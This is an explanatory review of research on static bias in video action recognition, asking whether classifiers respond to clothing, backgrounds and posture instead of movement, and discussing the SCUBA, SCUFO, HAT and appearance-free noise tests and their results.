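# Do action recognition models respond to clothing instead of movement? Uniforms, camouflage and helmets as confounds

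## What does it mean for an action classifier to rely on clothing?

Action recognition is the branch of computer vision that labels what people do in a video, such as "riding a bike", "shaking hands" or "mopping floor". An action classifier takes a clip, usually a few seconds long, and returns the name of an action. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki, 2025) lists surveillance cameras and gesture recognition among the expected uses of action recognition.

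We expect an action classifier to respond to movement, but clips also show clothes, tools and scenery that tend to go with the action. For example, many people filmed cycling wear helmets. A classifier trained on such footage may label a clip "cycling" because of the pedalling or because of the helmet, and we can't tell which from its accuracy on similar footage.

### From a clip to a label

The classifier receives a clip as a short sequence of still images. *Scaling 4D Representations* (2024) describes a model that receives 16 frames, taking every second frame of the video, each 224 by 224 pixels. For a video at 12 frames a second, the sequence covers about two and a half seconds. The model scores each of 174 possible actions and predicts the one with the highest score. Kobayashi and colleagues use only eight frames. In *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, Kay, Carreira and colleagues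 (2017) had one of their models score separate 16-frame pieces of longer videos, then averaged the scores.

Developers train the model by showing it clips with known labels, computing a loss (a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability) and adjusting the model's parameters to reduce the loss. Ordinary training does not mark which pixels belong to the action, so if a chin strap helps to predict the label, the model can reduce the loss by using the strap, just as it can by using a turning pedal.

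Most models in the literature belong to one of four families. A 3D convolutional network slides small filters over height, width and time together. *Towards an Effective Action-Region Tracking Framework for Fine-grained Video Action Recognition* (2025) describes C3D as the first deep network to learn from video this way. A two-stream network runs one network on ordinary frames and another on optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames, and combines their predictions. A transformer splits the video into small pieces of space and time and relates them through self-attention, which, according to *A Universal Action Space for General Behavior Analysis* (2026), allows richer interaction between appearance and motion. Video-language models such as ActionCLIP and X-CLIP, both described in *Context Matters* (2026), start from CLIP, which matches images with text, and add components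 that handle time. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) notes that researchers on first-person video still use the older designs as backbones and baselines.

The videos matter at least as much as the architecture. Kay and colleagues introduced Kinetics-400, which has 400 action classes and 306,245 clips of about ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video. UCF101, by Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012), has 13,320 YouTube clips in 101 classes, in groups whose clips can share a background or an actor. HMDB51 has 51 classes and draws on films and web videos. Serre Lab's *HMDB51* page lists 6,849 clips, while the Kinetics and UCF101 papers give 6,766. Something-Something V2 covers 174 actions with everyday objects, and *On the effectiveness of task granularity for transfer learning* (2018) reports its size as 220,847 videos.

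Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) built Something-Something partly in response to other action datasets. In *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, they observed that a video's label could often be predicted fairly accurately from a single image. They therefore reversed the usual order of collection by giving crowd workers a template, such as "dropping something into something", and asking them to choose the objects and film the action.

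### Static cues, motion cues and the helmet

A static cue, such as clothing, objects, posture or scenery, is visible in a single frame. A motion cue exists only in the change between frames. Kay and colleagues note that a model that processes each frame separately and pools the results may be unable to distinguish opening a door from closing it. They also compared the two halves of a two-stream network class by class. For "rock scissors paper", the optical-flow half was 5.3 times as accurate as the half that processed ordinary frames. For "making a sandwich", its accuracy was close to zero relative to the other half's. Those are 2017 models, but the contrast is easy to understand, because a sandwich is recognizable in a single frame.

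Static bias is researchers' term for excessive dependence on static cues. In *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) divide these cues by location. A background cue is outside the acting person, like the golf course behind a golf swing. A foreground cue is on the person or in their hands. Examples in the paper include swimsuits for swimming, guitars for guitar playing and bicycle helmets for cycling. The paper's test sets, SCUBA and SCUFO, are based on this division. SCUBA replaces the background, and SCUFO also freezes the clip.

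"Foreground" is still too broad a category for a question about clothing. A single video frame of a cyclist, with the street removed, shows a helmet and a jersey but also a bent back and a bicycle. A model that recognises cycling from this image may be using any of these.

| Foreground feature | In a cycling clip | After a change of clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Texture (surface pattern) | The print on a jersey | Different |
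| Colour | High-visibility yellow | Different |
| Outline | The rounded top of a helmet | Different if the new clothes are bulkier or the headgear changes |
| Posture | Bent back, one knee raised | The same, though a long coat may hide it |
| Held or ridden object | The bicycle | The same |

Posture is hard to classify as either appearance or movement. It is visible in a single frame, but the movement produces it, so a model that relies on posture is using some information about the action. In cycling, the bicycle is part of what the label means. The helmet is an appearance confound because it is correlated with the label in the data, but the movement doesn't produce it and the label doesn't require it.

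Such an association can arise in two ways, which *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes for text but which also apply to video. In confounding, the two things share a common cause, as when a road race leads people both to ride bicycles and to wear helmets. In selection, the way data is collected favours certain combinations. Kinetics may be an example of selection. Its makers searched YouTube by title, then used an image classifier, which saw one frame at a time, to find the moment in each video that looked most like the action. They were not much concerned about this step, because a clip contains hundreds of other frames in which appearance and motion can vary. This is only partly reassuring for clothing, because a helmet usually stays on for all ten seconds. However, the classifier chose a moment within a video, so it could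 favour helmets only where a video showed riders with and without them. The search by title probably had more influence on who appears.

### A criterion for ignoring clothing

Write m for the movement in a clip and a for the appearance of the person who makes it, and let f be the classifier. Then f ignores appearance when

f(m, a) = f(m, a') for every a and a'.

Suppose one could film the same ride twice, once with a helmet and once without. A classifier that meets the condition would give the same answer for both clips in this matched pair. The condition is a special case of what Veitch and colleagues call counterfactual invariance. They define X(z) as the input one would have seen if some factor Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, with probability 1, f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) for all z and z'.

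How strict this condition is depends on what f returns. A helmet that raises the score for cycling from 0.7 to 0.9 violates it if f returns the full list of scores, but not if f returns only the winning label. The usual summary is the flip rate, the fraction of matched pairs in which the predicted label changes. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert, 2026) computes it under the name divergence rate. Because the flip rate counts only label changes, it can be zero even when a model relies somewhat on clothing. That reliance would change the label only in clips where the movement is ambiguous.

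Real matched pairs are hard to find because people do not repeat a movement exactly, but ordinary test clips allow a weaker check. The action and the clothing both help to determine the pixels, and Veitch and colleagues prove that, for data with this structure, an invariant classifier's predictions are statistically independent of Z among examples with the same true label. In the running example, an invariant classifier should recognise helmeted and bareheaded cyclists equally often. Passing this check does not establish invariance, and *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes, 2023) shows that such independence does not even bound the degree of invariance. For example, a classifier might miss children who wear helmets and adults who do not, and the two errors could cancel in the totals. Failing the check is not conclusive either, because helmeted riders may well ride faster, and a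 classifier that used movement alone could then treat the two groups differently.

The composition of the training data also doesn't show whether a classifier relies on clothing. "Playing poker" in Kinetics shows mostly men, yet Kay and colleagues found that their classifier got every clip with female players right. They conjecture that it could use objects and motion patterns instead of physical appearance. In contrast, the classifier got many of the "crying" clips of people other than babies wrong. A classifier trained on a balanced dataset may still rely on clothing. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) constructs a toy language in which "isn't" occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, so the word alone carries no information about the label, but replacing "is" with "isn't" can still reverse the meaning. Similarly, helmets could be equally common under two labels and still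 affect predictions in combination with something else, such as a bat or handlebars.

### When clothing is a fair cue

A classifier that violates the condition has not necessarily made a mistake. A swimsuit does make swimming more likely, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

odds of swimming given a swimsuit = prior odds of swimming × P(swimsuit | swimming) / P(swimsuit | not swimming).

In a dataset like Kinetics, people who are not swimming are mostly doing things like cooking, playing the trombone or mowing a lawn. Few of them wear swimsuits, so the ratio on the right is large and a swimsuit is good evidence of swimming. At a public pool, nearly everyone wears a swimsuit whether or not they are swimming, so the ratio is close to 1 and the swimsuit provides almost no information. A classifier that still applies the ratio from its training data will tend to label sunbathers as swimmers.

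Whether clothing is a fair cue depends on whether its correlation with the action holds where the classifier is used. Li and colleagues accept that static cues can be valuable, and treat features as shortcuts when they work in one environment but not in others. Veitch and colleagues likewise say that whether a dependence is "spurious" has to be judged for each problem. A classifier that ignores clothing loses information that would help wherever the correlation holds, but it gains some stability when the correlation changes. If the action and the clothing shape the video in the same way in training and in the new setting, actions are equally frequent in both, and only the non-causal association between action and clothing shifts, then the best clothing-invariant classifier in training is also the best clothing-invariant classifier in the new setting. A classifier that used the new setting's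 own correlations might do better still.

Fairness can matter as well as accuracy. Veitch and colleagues point out that when Z is a protected attribute such as race, counterfactual invariance coincides with a standard definition of fairness. Băltărețu and colleagues test skin tone with a similar concern for fairness. One could object on the same grounds to a classifier that relies on religious dress, however well the dress predicted the label.

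### Four ways clothing can change a prediction

An action classifier can use clothing as a cue to the label. Băltărețu and colleagues imagine a model that associates a Hawaiian shirt with drinking a cocktail. Similarly, a model that associates helmets with cycling would label a pedestrian walking out of a shop in a new helmet as a cyclist. Such a model errs towards the actions that appeared with the garment in training.

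Clothing can also lower the contrast between the person and the background, as a dark jacket does at night. The classifier can then see less of the body, which makes both posture and movement harder to detect. Optical flow also becomes less accurate, because it depends on matching visible detail between frames. The same jacket should do little harm in front of a white wall.

A rain cape that hangs over the handlebars causes trouble for another reason. It covers the knees and changes the rider's outline, so the camera can't see much of the pedalling, whatever colour the cape is.

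Finally, a garment may carry a pattern that the model has never seen. The errors should then scatter over many labels and shrink once developers add the pattern to training clips of all kinds. In a possibly related result, Băltărețu and colleagues found that predictions changed with the skin texture of simulated actors, but almost no pair of skin tones differed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons. They suggest that the models may be sensitive to appearance in general without a selective bias, but add that the simulation's limited realism could have hidden one.

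All four effects violate f(m, a) = f(m, a'), but only the cue to the label is strictly a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training and fails when conditions change. A flipped label therefore shows that appearance mattered, but not why. The effects are hardest to separate for camouflage. A classifier could plausibly have learned camouflage as a cue, since UCF101 has a class called "Military Parade" and Kinetics has "marching" and "playing paintball". The same uniform may also blend into foliage, break up the wearer's outline and carry an unfamiliar print. Filming the wearer against a plain wall would remove only the blending.

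## How much do classifiers take from the setting, and how much from the person?

Researchers studied the setting before they studied clothing, and they began by hiding the person. In *Human Action Recognition without Human*, He, Shirakabe and colleagues (2016) blacked out the centre of every frame in a UCF101 test set and tested a two-stream network on what was left. Its accuracy was 47.42%, compared with about 1% for guessing among the 101 classes. Accuracy was 56.91% when they kept only the centre and 84.30% when they used whole frames.

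These figures overlap, so they don't show how much of the network's accuracy comes from the setting and how much from the person. If the network also recognised the whole version of every clip it recognised from one part, then it recognised at least 20% of all clips both from the setting alone and from the person alone (47.42 + 56.91 − 84.30). For those clips, we can't tell from accuracy which part the network used when both were visible.

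The masks were also crude. He and colleagues covered the middle of the picture rather than the person's outline, so an arm could fall outside the mask and a patch of lawn inside it. They did not retrain the network, so large black areas were new to it, which probably lowered both scores. Still, hiding the centre reduced the score of the half that processed optical flow from 80.33% to 26.80%, and that of the half that processed ordinary frames only from 74.86% to 45.33%. One would expect this difference, because people produce most of the movement in these videos and hiding them removes more motion than scenery.

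Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) masked out the people in Kinetics and retrained a model on the masked videos. In their example frames, the surroundings are clearly enough to guess "parasailing" and "driving tractor". They also show a clip from a soccer field that 3D networks labelled as shooting a goal, regardless of what the person was doing. In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019) called this reliance on the setting "scene bias". Their example is a man singing on a baseball field, whom a biased model might label as playing baseball.

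### How much the datasets give away

A classifier can only learn such a shortcut if the dataset offers it. Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018), in *RESOUND*, proposed a measure of how much a dataset D favours a given kind of information φ, which they call representation bias:

B(D, φ) = log [ M(D, φ) / M_rnd ]

Here M(D, φ) is the best accuracy achievable on D using φ alone, and M_rnd is the accuracy of random guessing. A value of zero means φ is useless for the task.

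To measure scene bias, researchers run single frames through an image network trained to recognise places, then fit a linear classifier from its features to the action labels. The score is the natural logarithm of the classifier's accuracy divided by the accuracy of guessing. For UCF101, Choi and colleagues report 59.7% accuracy against 1.0% for guessing, which gives a scene bias of 4.09.

Li, Li and Vasconcelos repeated this with one network trained on objects and another trained on attributes of people. They report a people bias of 4.23 for UCF101, 2.98 for HMDB51 and 4.31 for Kinetics. Inverting the formula gives accuracies of about 69%, 39% and 19% respectively. They describe Kinetics as the most biased dataset, but the measure partly reflects the number of classes. A perfect classifier would score log 400 = 5.99 on Kinetics and only 4.62 on UCF101. Relative to these maximums, single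 frames reveal much more about the action in UCF101 than in Kinetics.

The paper uses uniforms as an example of people bias. Videos of military marching usually show groups in uniform from a distance, whereas videos of hair brushing are mostly close-ups of faces. The network trained on people's attributes processed whole frames, so its features can reflect the parade ground as well as the uniforms, and 4.23 is therefore not a measurement of clothing alone. The place network likewise processed the people in the frame. This overlap may be one reason why the three biases are so close in every dataset, which Li, Li and Vasconcelos attribute to an interdependency between them.

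The Diving48 dataset, built to reduce these biases, has 18,404 clips of competitive dives in 48 classes, some of which differ only in the number of somersaults. Every clip has a board, a pool and spectators, and the divers look more or less alike. Clothing is therefore nearly constant across classes and gives a classifier little help in telling them apart. People bias falls to 1.44, or about 9% accuracy. An image-based network that scored 85.1% on UCF101 from three frames per video scored 16.77% on Diving48, though part of that gap must come from the difficulty of telling one dive from another.

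A high value shows only that a shortcut is available. Testing whether a classifier uses it requires changing the video and seeing whether the prediction changes.

### A person from one class on the background of another

HAT Action Swap measures how much a classifier relies on the person and how much on the setting by putting the two in conflict. Chung, Wu and Russakovsky introduced HAT in 2022. They cut people out of Kinetics videos and filled in the holes left in the backgrounds. Each test clip combines a person from class A with a background from class B, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. Swap Human Accuracy is the share of clips for which the model predicts A, and Swap Background Error is the share for which it predicts B.

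In December 2025, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky ran the test on several kinds of model in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*. Slow-Only is a conventional action classifier. CLIP and SigLIP2 are image-text models, and they received only the middle frame of each clip. InternVL3 is a video-language model, which takes several frames and a question. It chose among five answers: the person's action, the background's action and three random wrong ones. The other models were tested on both this five-way choice and the full list of 400 Kinetics labels. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

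| Model | Choices | Person's action (%) | Background's action (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 400 | 11.71 | 26.24 | 62.05 |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.32 | 15.07 | 80.61 |
| SigLIP2 | 400 | 4.06 | 20.01 | 75.93 |
| Slow-Only | 5 | 35.81 | 55.41 | 8.78 |
| CLIP | 5 | 29.25 | 53.66 | 17.09 |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 25.46 | 58.91 | 15.63 |
| InternVL3-8B | 5 | 40.29 | 48.84 | 10.87 |
| InternVL3-78B | 5 | 45.73 | 48.39 | 5.88 |

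Every model chose the background's action more often than the person's. In the five-way test, where guessing would pick each action 20% of the time, the gap was large for the two image-text models and small for the larger InternVL3.

The last column shows that the two scores are only roughly opposites, although Zhou and colleagues treat one as falling when the other rises. With 400 labels to choose from, CLIP gave neither the person's action nor the background's in four clips out of five. The composite pictures may have disrupted its predictions, or 400 labels may simply be a lot for one frame. Between the 8-billion and the 78-billion-parameter InternVL3, accuracy on the person rose by 5.4 points and the background error hardly changed, because the gain came almost entirely from fewer unrelated answers. Giving InternVL3 more frames was more useful, since it raised accuracy on the person and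 lowered the background error.

CLIP's results also vary widely by class. When the background came from "presenting weather forecast", CLIP named that class in 89.09% of clips, compared with 75.38% for "decorating the christmas tree", 70.37% for "cutting pineapple" and zero for "dancing ballet". This may be because a weather map is distinctive and ballet can take place in many rooms. The backgrounds also seem to include more than the setting. Cutting out only the person would leave the tree and probably the pineapple, which belong to the action at least as much as to the setting.

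Instructions can shift the balance a little. When asked neutrally what action was being performed, GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that accepts images, gave the person's action in 39.14% of clips and the background's in 51.40%. When told to ignore the background, it gave the person's action in 40.92% and the background's in 46.99%. The best of twenty prompts written by another model brought these figures to 46.70% and 41.55%, though choosing that prompt after seeing the scores somewhat overstates the improvement. When Zhou and colleagues told the model to look at the background and not the person, it still named the person's action in 35.82% of clips, so a prompt evidently does not confine the model to one part of the picture. GPT-4o mini and InternVL3 are also old models, and their percentages may not hold for their successors.

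The main difficulty with using Swap Human Accuracy to study clothing is that it gives credit for any cue from the person. A model that labels a clip "swimming" because of a swimsuit scores the same as one that relies on the strokes. The hand-written prompt that favoured the person even asked for an answer based on "posture, appearance, and movement".

Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only from scratch on 50 Kinetics classes, once with whole frames and once with everything except the person set to black. On ordinary test clips, the model trained on whole frames reached 49.93% accuracy and the one trained on people only reached 23.46%, against 2% for guessing. The person's clothes, posture and movement together were therefore enough for a bit less than half of the whole-frame accuracy. Some of the drop is to be expected, because the mask also removed objects and water, and a swimmer is hard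 to recognise without water.

A July 2025 study of CLIP adds only weak evidence of background reliance. In *Advancing Vision-based Human Action Recognition*, Jain, Kappan and Sharma (2025) masked parts of UCF101 frames. They masked chosen features for only one class, "Cricket Shot", hiding the grass, the pitch, the net or the player, and CLIP never gave the correct label. They suggest that CLIP puts more weight on grass and the general scene than on the action. However, their appendix shows that without masking, all 300 of CLIP's predictions for this class were "Javelin Throw", so accuracy was already zero and masking could not lower it.

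The random masks in the same study blacked out pixels all over the frame. With half the pixels gone, CLIP often mistook "Apply Eye Makeup" for "Shaving Beard". This is evidence about robustness, but it doesn't separate the effect of the person from that of the setting. The unmasked results are more relevant to uniforms. CLIP labelled all 300 "Military Parade" frames correctly, with an average confidence of 0.91, so a single frame is enough for that class. Uniforms, straight ranks and a street lined with spectators could each be the reason.

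### Replacing the background and stopping the movement

Separating a person's appearance from their movement requires removing the movement as well. Li, Liu and colleagues did this with SCUBA and SCUFO, in the most detailed such experiment described here so far.

They first needed a mask for each frame, marking which pixels belong to the foreground. For HMDB51, they used hand-drawn outlines of people, available for 256 test videos in 21 classes. For UCF101, they had only rectangular boxes around people, for 910 videos in 24 classes. Kinetics-400 had no annotations, so they combined the output of a program that finds people with that of another that finds the most conspicuous object. After discarding videos with very small masks, they had 10,190 left.

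Each SCUBA frame keeps the original pixels inside the mask and takes all others from a new still image. If m is the mask (1 for foreground, 0 elsewhere), x the original frame and z the new background, the result is

x̂ = m · x + (1 − m) · z

at every pixel. The backgrounds came from three sources: photographs of places, pictures generated from prompts such as a painting of a conference room in a surreal style, and coloured wavy stripes. A SCUFO clip is one random frame of a SCUBA clip, repeated for the full length. It has the same person on the same new background, and nothing moves.

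A model that ignores the background should do well on SCUBA, and one that depends on movement should fail on SCUFO. Contrasted accuracy counts a clip only if the model gets the moving version right and the frozen version wrong. Subtracting it from SCUBA accuracy gives the share of clips that the model gets right in both versions. The table shows the results for Swin-T, a small video transformer, without any training against static bias, with this share in the last row.

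| Swin-T accuracy (%) | Kinetics-400 | HMDB51 | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.25 | 1.96 | 0.99 |
| Original clips | 73.95 | 73.92 | 96.21 |
| SCUBA (new background) | 41.74 | 43.93 | 42.31 |
| SCUFO (new background, frozen) | 18.17 | 20.46 | 5.78 |
| Contrasted accuracy | 25.93 | 27.84 | 36.82 |
| Right both moving and frozen | 15.81 | 16.09 | 5.49 |

On Kinetics-400, Swin-T's accuracy fell by 32 percentage points when the background changed. With only a motionless cut-out on an irrelevant background, it still chose the correct label out of 400 in 18.17% of cases, about 73 times the rate expected by chance. This is strong evidence that the model can identify the label from static features of the foreground. Movement also mattered, since removing it made Swin-T misclassify 62% of the clips it had otherwise classified correctly.

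HMDB51 shows almost the same pattern. On UCF101, however, frozen accuracy was only 5.78%, even though single frames reveal more about the action in UCF101 than in the other datasets. This is probably because its static cues are mainly in the background, such as pools and bowling alleys, and replacing the background removes them. The type of new background also affected the results. In the paper's supplement, frozen accuracy on UCF101 was 10.82% with stripes and 3.48% with photographs of places, perhaps because a photograph of a place suggests some other action and stripes suggest none.

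In the supplement, more capable models had higher scores on both tests. The table gives their Kinetics-400 results, averaged over the three kinds of background. VideoMAE learned from video by filling in missing pieces. UniFormerV2, like X-CLIP, starts from CLIP.

| Model | Original (%) | SCUBA (%) | SCUFO (%) | Contrasted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 73.95 | 41.74 | 18.17 | 25.93 |
| VideoMAE | 80.00 | 52.45 | 24.68 | 29.76 |
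| X-CLIP | 84.13 | 56.11 | 33.47 | 25.34 |
| UniFormerV2 | 88.12 | 69.21 | 44.44 | 27.06 |

UniFormerV2 handled new backgrounds far better than Swin-T, and it recognised nearly half of the frozen cut-outs. Li and colleagues regard this as strong static bias inherited from CLIP. That is a fair reading, but the result could also reflect skill at reading posture. A person who understands movement would also say "golf" when shown a still of a golfer at the top of the swing. Frozen accuracy rises both when a model relies on clothing and when it gets better at reading posture. Contrasted accuracy has the same weakness, since a model loses a point each time it correctly recognises a still. Contrasted accuracy stays between 25% and 30% for all four models, while their other scores vary widely.

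The amount of video a model has trained on also seems to matter. Swin-T reached its HMDB51 results after training on Kinetics-400. A version trained only on still images before HMDB51 scored about 20% on SCUBA and 16% on SCUFO, and its contrasted accuracy of 6.56% shows that movement added little. Li and colleagues suppose that Kinetics-400 is large enough for its static cues to be reasonably balanced. HMDB51 is small and may not have enough clips for a model to learn what the movements look like.

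### Adding a still figure from another action

Video models normally receive moving pictures, so a frozen clip is an unusual input. The conflicting-figure test avoids this problem by keeping the movement and adding a motionless figure from another video. The researchers start from a SCUBA clip with a striped background. They cut the person out of one frame of a video with a different label and paste this figure into every frame of the SCUBA clip, where it does not overlap the moving person. They then resize the result to the original dimensions. The finished clip might show a golfer swinging beside a motionless tennis player. The correct label is the moving person's.

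In the multi-class version of the test, the model chooses among all the labels in the dataset. In the binary version, it chooses only between the moving figure's label and the still figure's, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. All these clips have striped backgrounds, so the fair comparison is with SCUBA clips on stripes, not with the SCUBA average.

| Swin-T accuracy (%) | Kinetics-400 | HMDB51 | UCF101 |
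|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, no added figure | 44.75 | 41.41 | 54.94 |
| Stripes and a still figure | 25.25 | 36.58 | 44.65 |
| Same clips, two labels only | 72.83 | 85.03 | 81.94 |

The added figure lowered Swin-T's accuracy by almost 20 points on Kinetics-400, about 10 on UCF101 and 5 on HMDB51. In the binary version, the correct label usually won, but the still figure's label beat it in 27% of Kinetics-400 clips, 18% of UCF101 clips and 15% of HMDB51 clips.

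Foreground appearance may not account for all of the 20-point loss. If the picture had to be enlarged to fit a second figure, resizing it made the moving person smaller. A second human body may also lower accuracy without suggesting any particular action. Pasting in a figure that suggests no action, such as someone standing with their arms at their sides, would help show how much of the loss comes from these effects. The binary score is less exposed to them because it compares only two labels, but it has no such control either. The moving figure also has its own clothes and posture, so a model could choose that figure's label because of those rather than its movement.

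UniFormerV2's results suggest that better models do not necessarily avoid the problem. It scored 42.11% on the Kinetics-400 conflict clips, well above Swin-T. On the HMDB51 conflict clips it scored 34.10%, slightly below Swin-T's 36.58%, even though it was nine points more accurate on the original HMDB51 clips.

### How much of this is clothing?

The claim that a model classifies actions by the person's appearance rests on comparing accuracy across three sets of clips, which don't all cover the same videos. The original accuracies come from the full test sets, while SCUBA and SCUFO include only videos with usable masks, which cover about half of the Kinetics-400 validation set and 24 of the 101 classes in UCF101. If the masked videos were easier or harder than the rest, the 32-point drop would partly reflect this selection. The comparison between moving and frozen clips does not have this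 problem, because SCUBA and SCUFO come from the same videos.

Pasting people onto new backgrounds also leaves artifacts. Edges can flicker as the mask changes from frame to frame. The new background stays still even where the original camera followed the action, so a runner the camera kept centered now appears to run on the spot. In UCF101, the boxes around people also include some of the old background.

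The effect of the new background seems to depend on the model. On HMDB51, TSM, a network that mixes information between neighbouring frames, scored 45.09% with photographs behind the person and 26.84% with stripes. Swin-T lost only about six points with stripes, and on UCF101 it did better with them. The people and movements were identical, so TSM's 18-point gap must come from the new background itself. That makes it hard to say how much of the drop in accuracy from the original clips to SCUBA comes from losing the original setting, such as a golf course, and how much comes from the image looking unnatural.

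ARAS is a collection of real clips showing Kinetics-400 actions in rare scenes. Li and colleagues found that Swin-T scored 60.17% on it, about 14 points below its ordinary accuracy, compared with a drop of 32 points on SCUBA. This suggests that SCUBA overstates how much accuracy falls when someone performs an ordinary action in an unusual place. The comparison is not conclusive, because the two test sets contain different clips and a rare scene may still contain helpful objects.

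Li and colleagues checked their clips with paid online workers, who recognised the action in 85.19% of Kinetics-400 SCUBA videos, 86.33% of those from HMDB51 and 96.15% of those from UCF101. They conclude that the videos preserve enough of the action for humans to recognise it. However, the workers had an easier task than the models, because each video came with a named action and they only had to say whether the moving parts showed it. They could answer yes, no or can't tell. Three workers judged each video, and the majority answer counted.

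To guard against people who always answer yes, almost half of the questions paired a synthetic video with a wrong label, and workers had to get at least 90% of those right for their answers to count. But a random wrong label, such as "pouring a drink" for a video of golf, is easy to reject. Choosing among 400 labels, some of them very similar, is much harder, and the humans never did it. Their 85% therefore can't be compared directly with Swin-T's 41.74%. The check does show that the masks did not ruin most of the clips.

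Even with perfect masks, frozen accuracy would not measure reliance on clothing, because a still cut-out also shows posture and held objects. The Kinetics-400 masks include the most conspicuous object, so a cut-out of an archer may well include the bow. Posture and objects alone could account for the 18.17% frozen accuracy on that dataset. The HMDB51 masks contain only people, which should remove many objects, and frozen accuracy was no lower there (20.46%). This comparison is too loose to show that objects matter less than posture and clothes, because the HMDB51 model had fewer labels to choose from and had trained on different data.

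Clothing could influence more than 18.17% of clips, because that figure counts only those in which static features were enough to determine the answer without movement. Clips in which clothing affects the answer only in combination with movement would count as successes for motion in contrasted accuracy. Frozen clips are also unfamiliar, so a model might use clothing in ordinary videos and still fail when everything stops. Tests that leave only motion visible, for example with moving dots, instead measure what a model can recognize without static features.

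The obvious way to separate the effect of clothing from that of movement would be to change the clothes and keep the movement. Li and colleagues considered this and found it hard to do by editing existing footage. An editor can cut away a background because it has its own pixels, but a jersey occupies the same pixels as the movement of the person wearing it.

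## Can classifiers recognise an action when only motion is visible?

Researchers can remove appearance from a video and keep only the movement, rather than just changing a person's clothes. Ilic, Pock and Wildes (2022) did this to every clip in UCF101 in *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?* In their Appearance Free Dataset, the person and the background consist of the same random coloured dots. A single frame looks like television static, and the person becomes visible only when the frames play in order. SCUFO instead keeps the person visible and removes the movement.

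Ilic and colleagues regard these noise clips as synthetic camouflage. They were motivated partly by surveillance of people who disguise what they are doing, and they doubted that anyone could find many real videos of camouflaged people. The noise is an extreme case, because no real uniform matches its surroundings this closely.

### From an ordinary clip to moving noise

The conversion starts with one frame of noise, R₀, the same size as the video. Each pixel has random red, green and blue values that don't depend on its neighbours. A program called RAFT then estimates the optical flow F between each pair of neighbouring frames in the original clip. If a cyclist's knee moves three pixels to the right, the noise at the knee's position moves three pixels to the right as well. Every other pixel follows its own flow, and the result is the next noise frame:

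R_t = warp(R_{t−1}, F_{t−1,t})

As the knee moves, its dots overwrite those in its path, and dots from R₀ fill the gap behind it. Each dot keeps its exact colour as it moves. Ilic and colleagues also tried other methods, such as blending neighbouring pixels, but these left artifacts that at worst revealed the moving person's edges in a single frame.

ResNet50, an image network, was trained on one frame at a time to check that single noise frames were uninformative. It reached 65.6% accuracy on ordinary UCF101 frames and 1.1% on noise frames, about the same as guessing. On pictures of the optical flow, it reached 29.4%. These pictures have no texture, but they show the outline of whatever moves, and violin playing and knitting are recognisable in them.

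The same outlines become visible again when a noise clip plays, because moving dots stand out against still ones. The clip completely hides the print and colour of a jersey, but it may still show the shape of a long coat or the swing of a skirt. Held and ridden objects also move, so a model that recognises cycling in the noise may be detecting the bicycle.

### What people and models recognise in the noise

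Ilic and colleagues tested ten volunteers on five actions: swinging on a swing, lunges, push-ups, pull-ups and jumping jacks. The researchers chose these actions because an image network often confused them in single frames. Each volunteer studied four labelled clips per action and then classified 90 ordinary clips. After a rest, they did the same with noise clips. Their accuracy was 98.9% on ordinary clips and 89.8% on noise clips.

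The volunteers in Ilic and colleagues' study usually needed longer to recognise the noise clips, which repeated until they answered. They did best on push-ups and jumping jacks, getting 95% of each right, but mistook 13% of pull-ups for lunges. The clips they most often got wrong tended to have sudden, fast camera movement, which shifts the dots across the whole frame.

The researchers trained each model design separately on ordinary clips and on noise clips. The table shows the accuracy of some of these models. SlowFast runs two networks at different frame rates, and "Fast" is its high-frame-rate network alone. MViT is a transformer.

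| Model | Input | 101 actions, ordinary (%) | 101 actions, noise (%) | 5 actions, ordinary (%) | 5 actions, noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | One frame | 65.6 | 1.1 | 74.2 | 20.1 |
| I3D | Frames | 67.8 | 43.3 | 95.6 | 55.1 |
| X3D-M | Frames | 81.5 | 58.2 | 98.8 | 71.5 |
| SlowFast | Frames | 82.9 | 55.4 | 91.0 | 70.2 |
| Fast | Frames | 50.5 | 45.9 | 71.4 | 65.7 |
| MViT | Frames | 82.9 | 39.8 | 95.1 | 22.2 |
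| I3D | Optical flow | 54.5 | 44.4 | 74.4 | 59.7 |
| TwoStream | Both | 76.1 | 29.3 | 78.1 | 62.3 |
| E2S-X3D | Both | 85.7 | 73.9 | 99.4 | 90.8 |
| People | Video | – | – | 98.9 | 89.8 |

Every video model did far better than guessing on the 101 noise classes, so 3D convolutional networks, two-stream networks and transformers can all learn something from motion alone. Most were much less accurate than on ordinary clips, with an average loss of about 29 points. But the size of the loss is a poor measure of how well a model handles motion. Fast lost only 4.6 points because it started low, and X3D-M was still 12 points more accurate than Fast on noise. MViT was 39.8% accurate with 101 actions to choose from but barely beat chance with five, which looks more like a problem in training than an inability to process motion.

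Ilic and colleagues responded to these results by designing E2S-X3D, a two-stream network with one X3D network for ordinary frames and a smaller one for optical flow from RAFT. It was the most accurate model on both kinds of clip, and it matched the volunteers' accuracy on the five actions.

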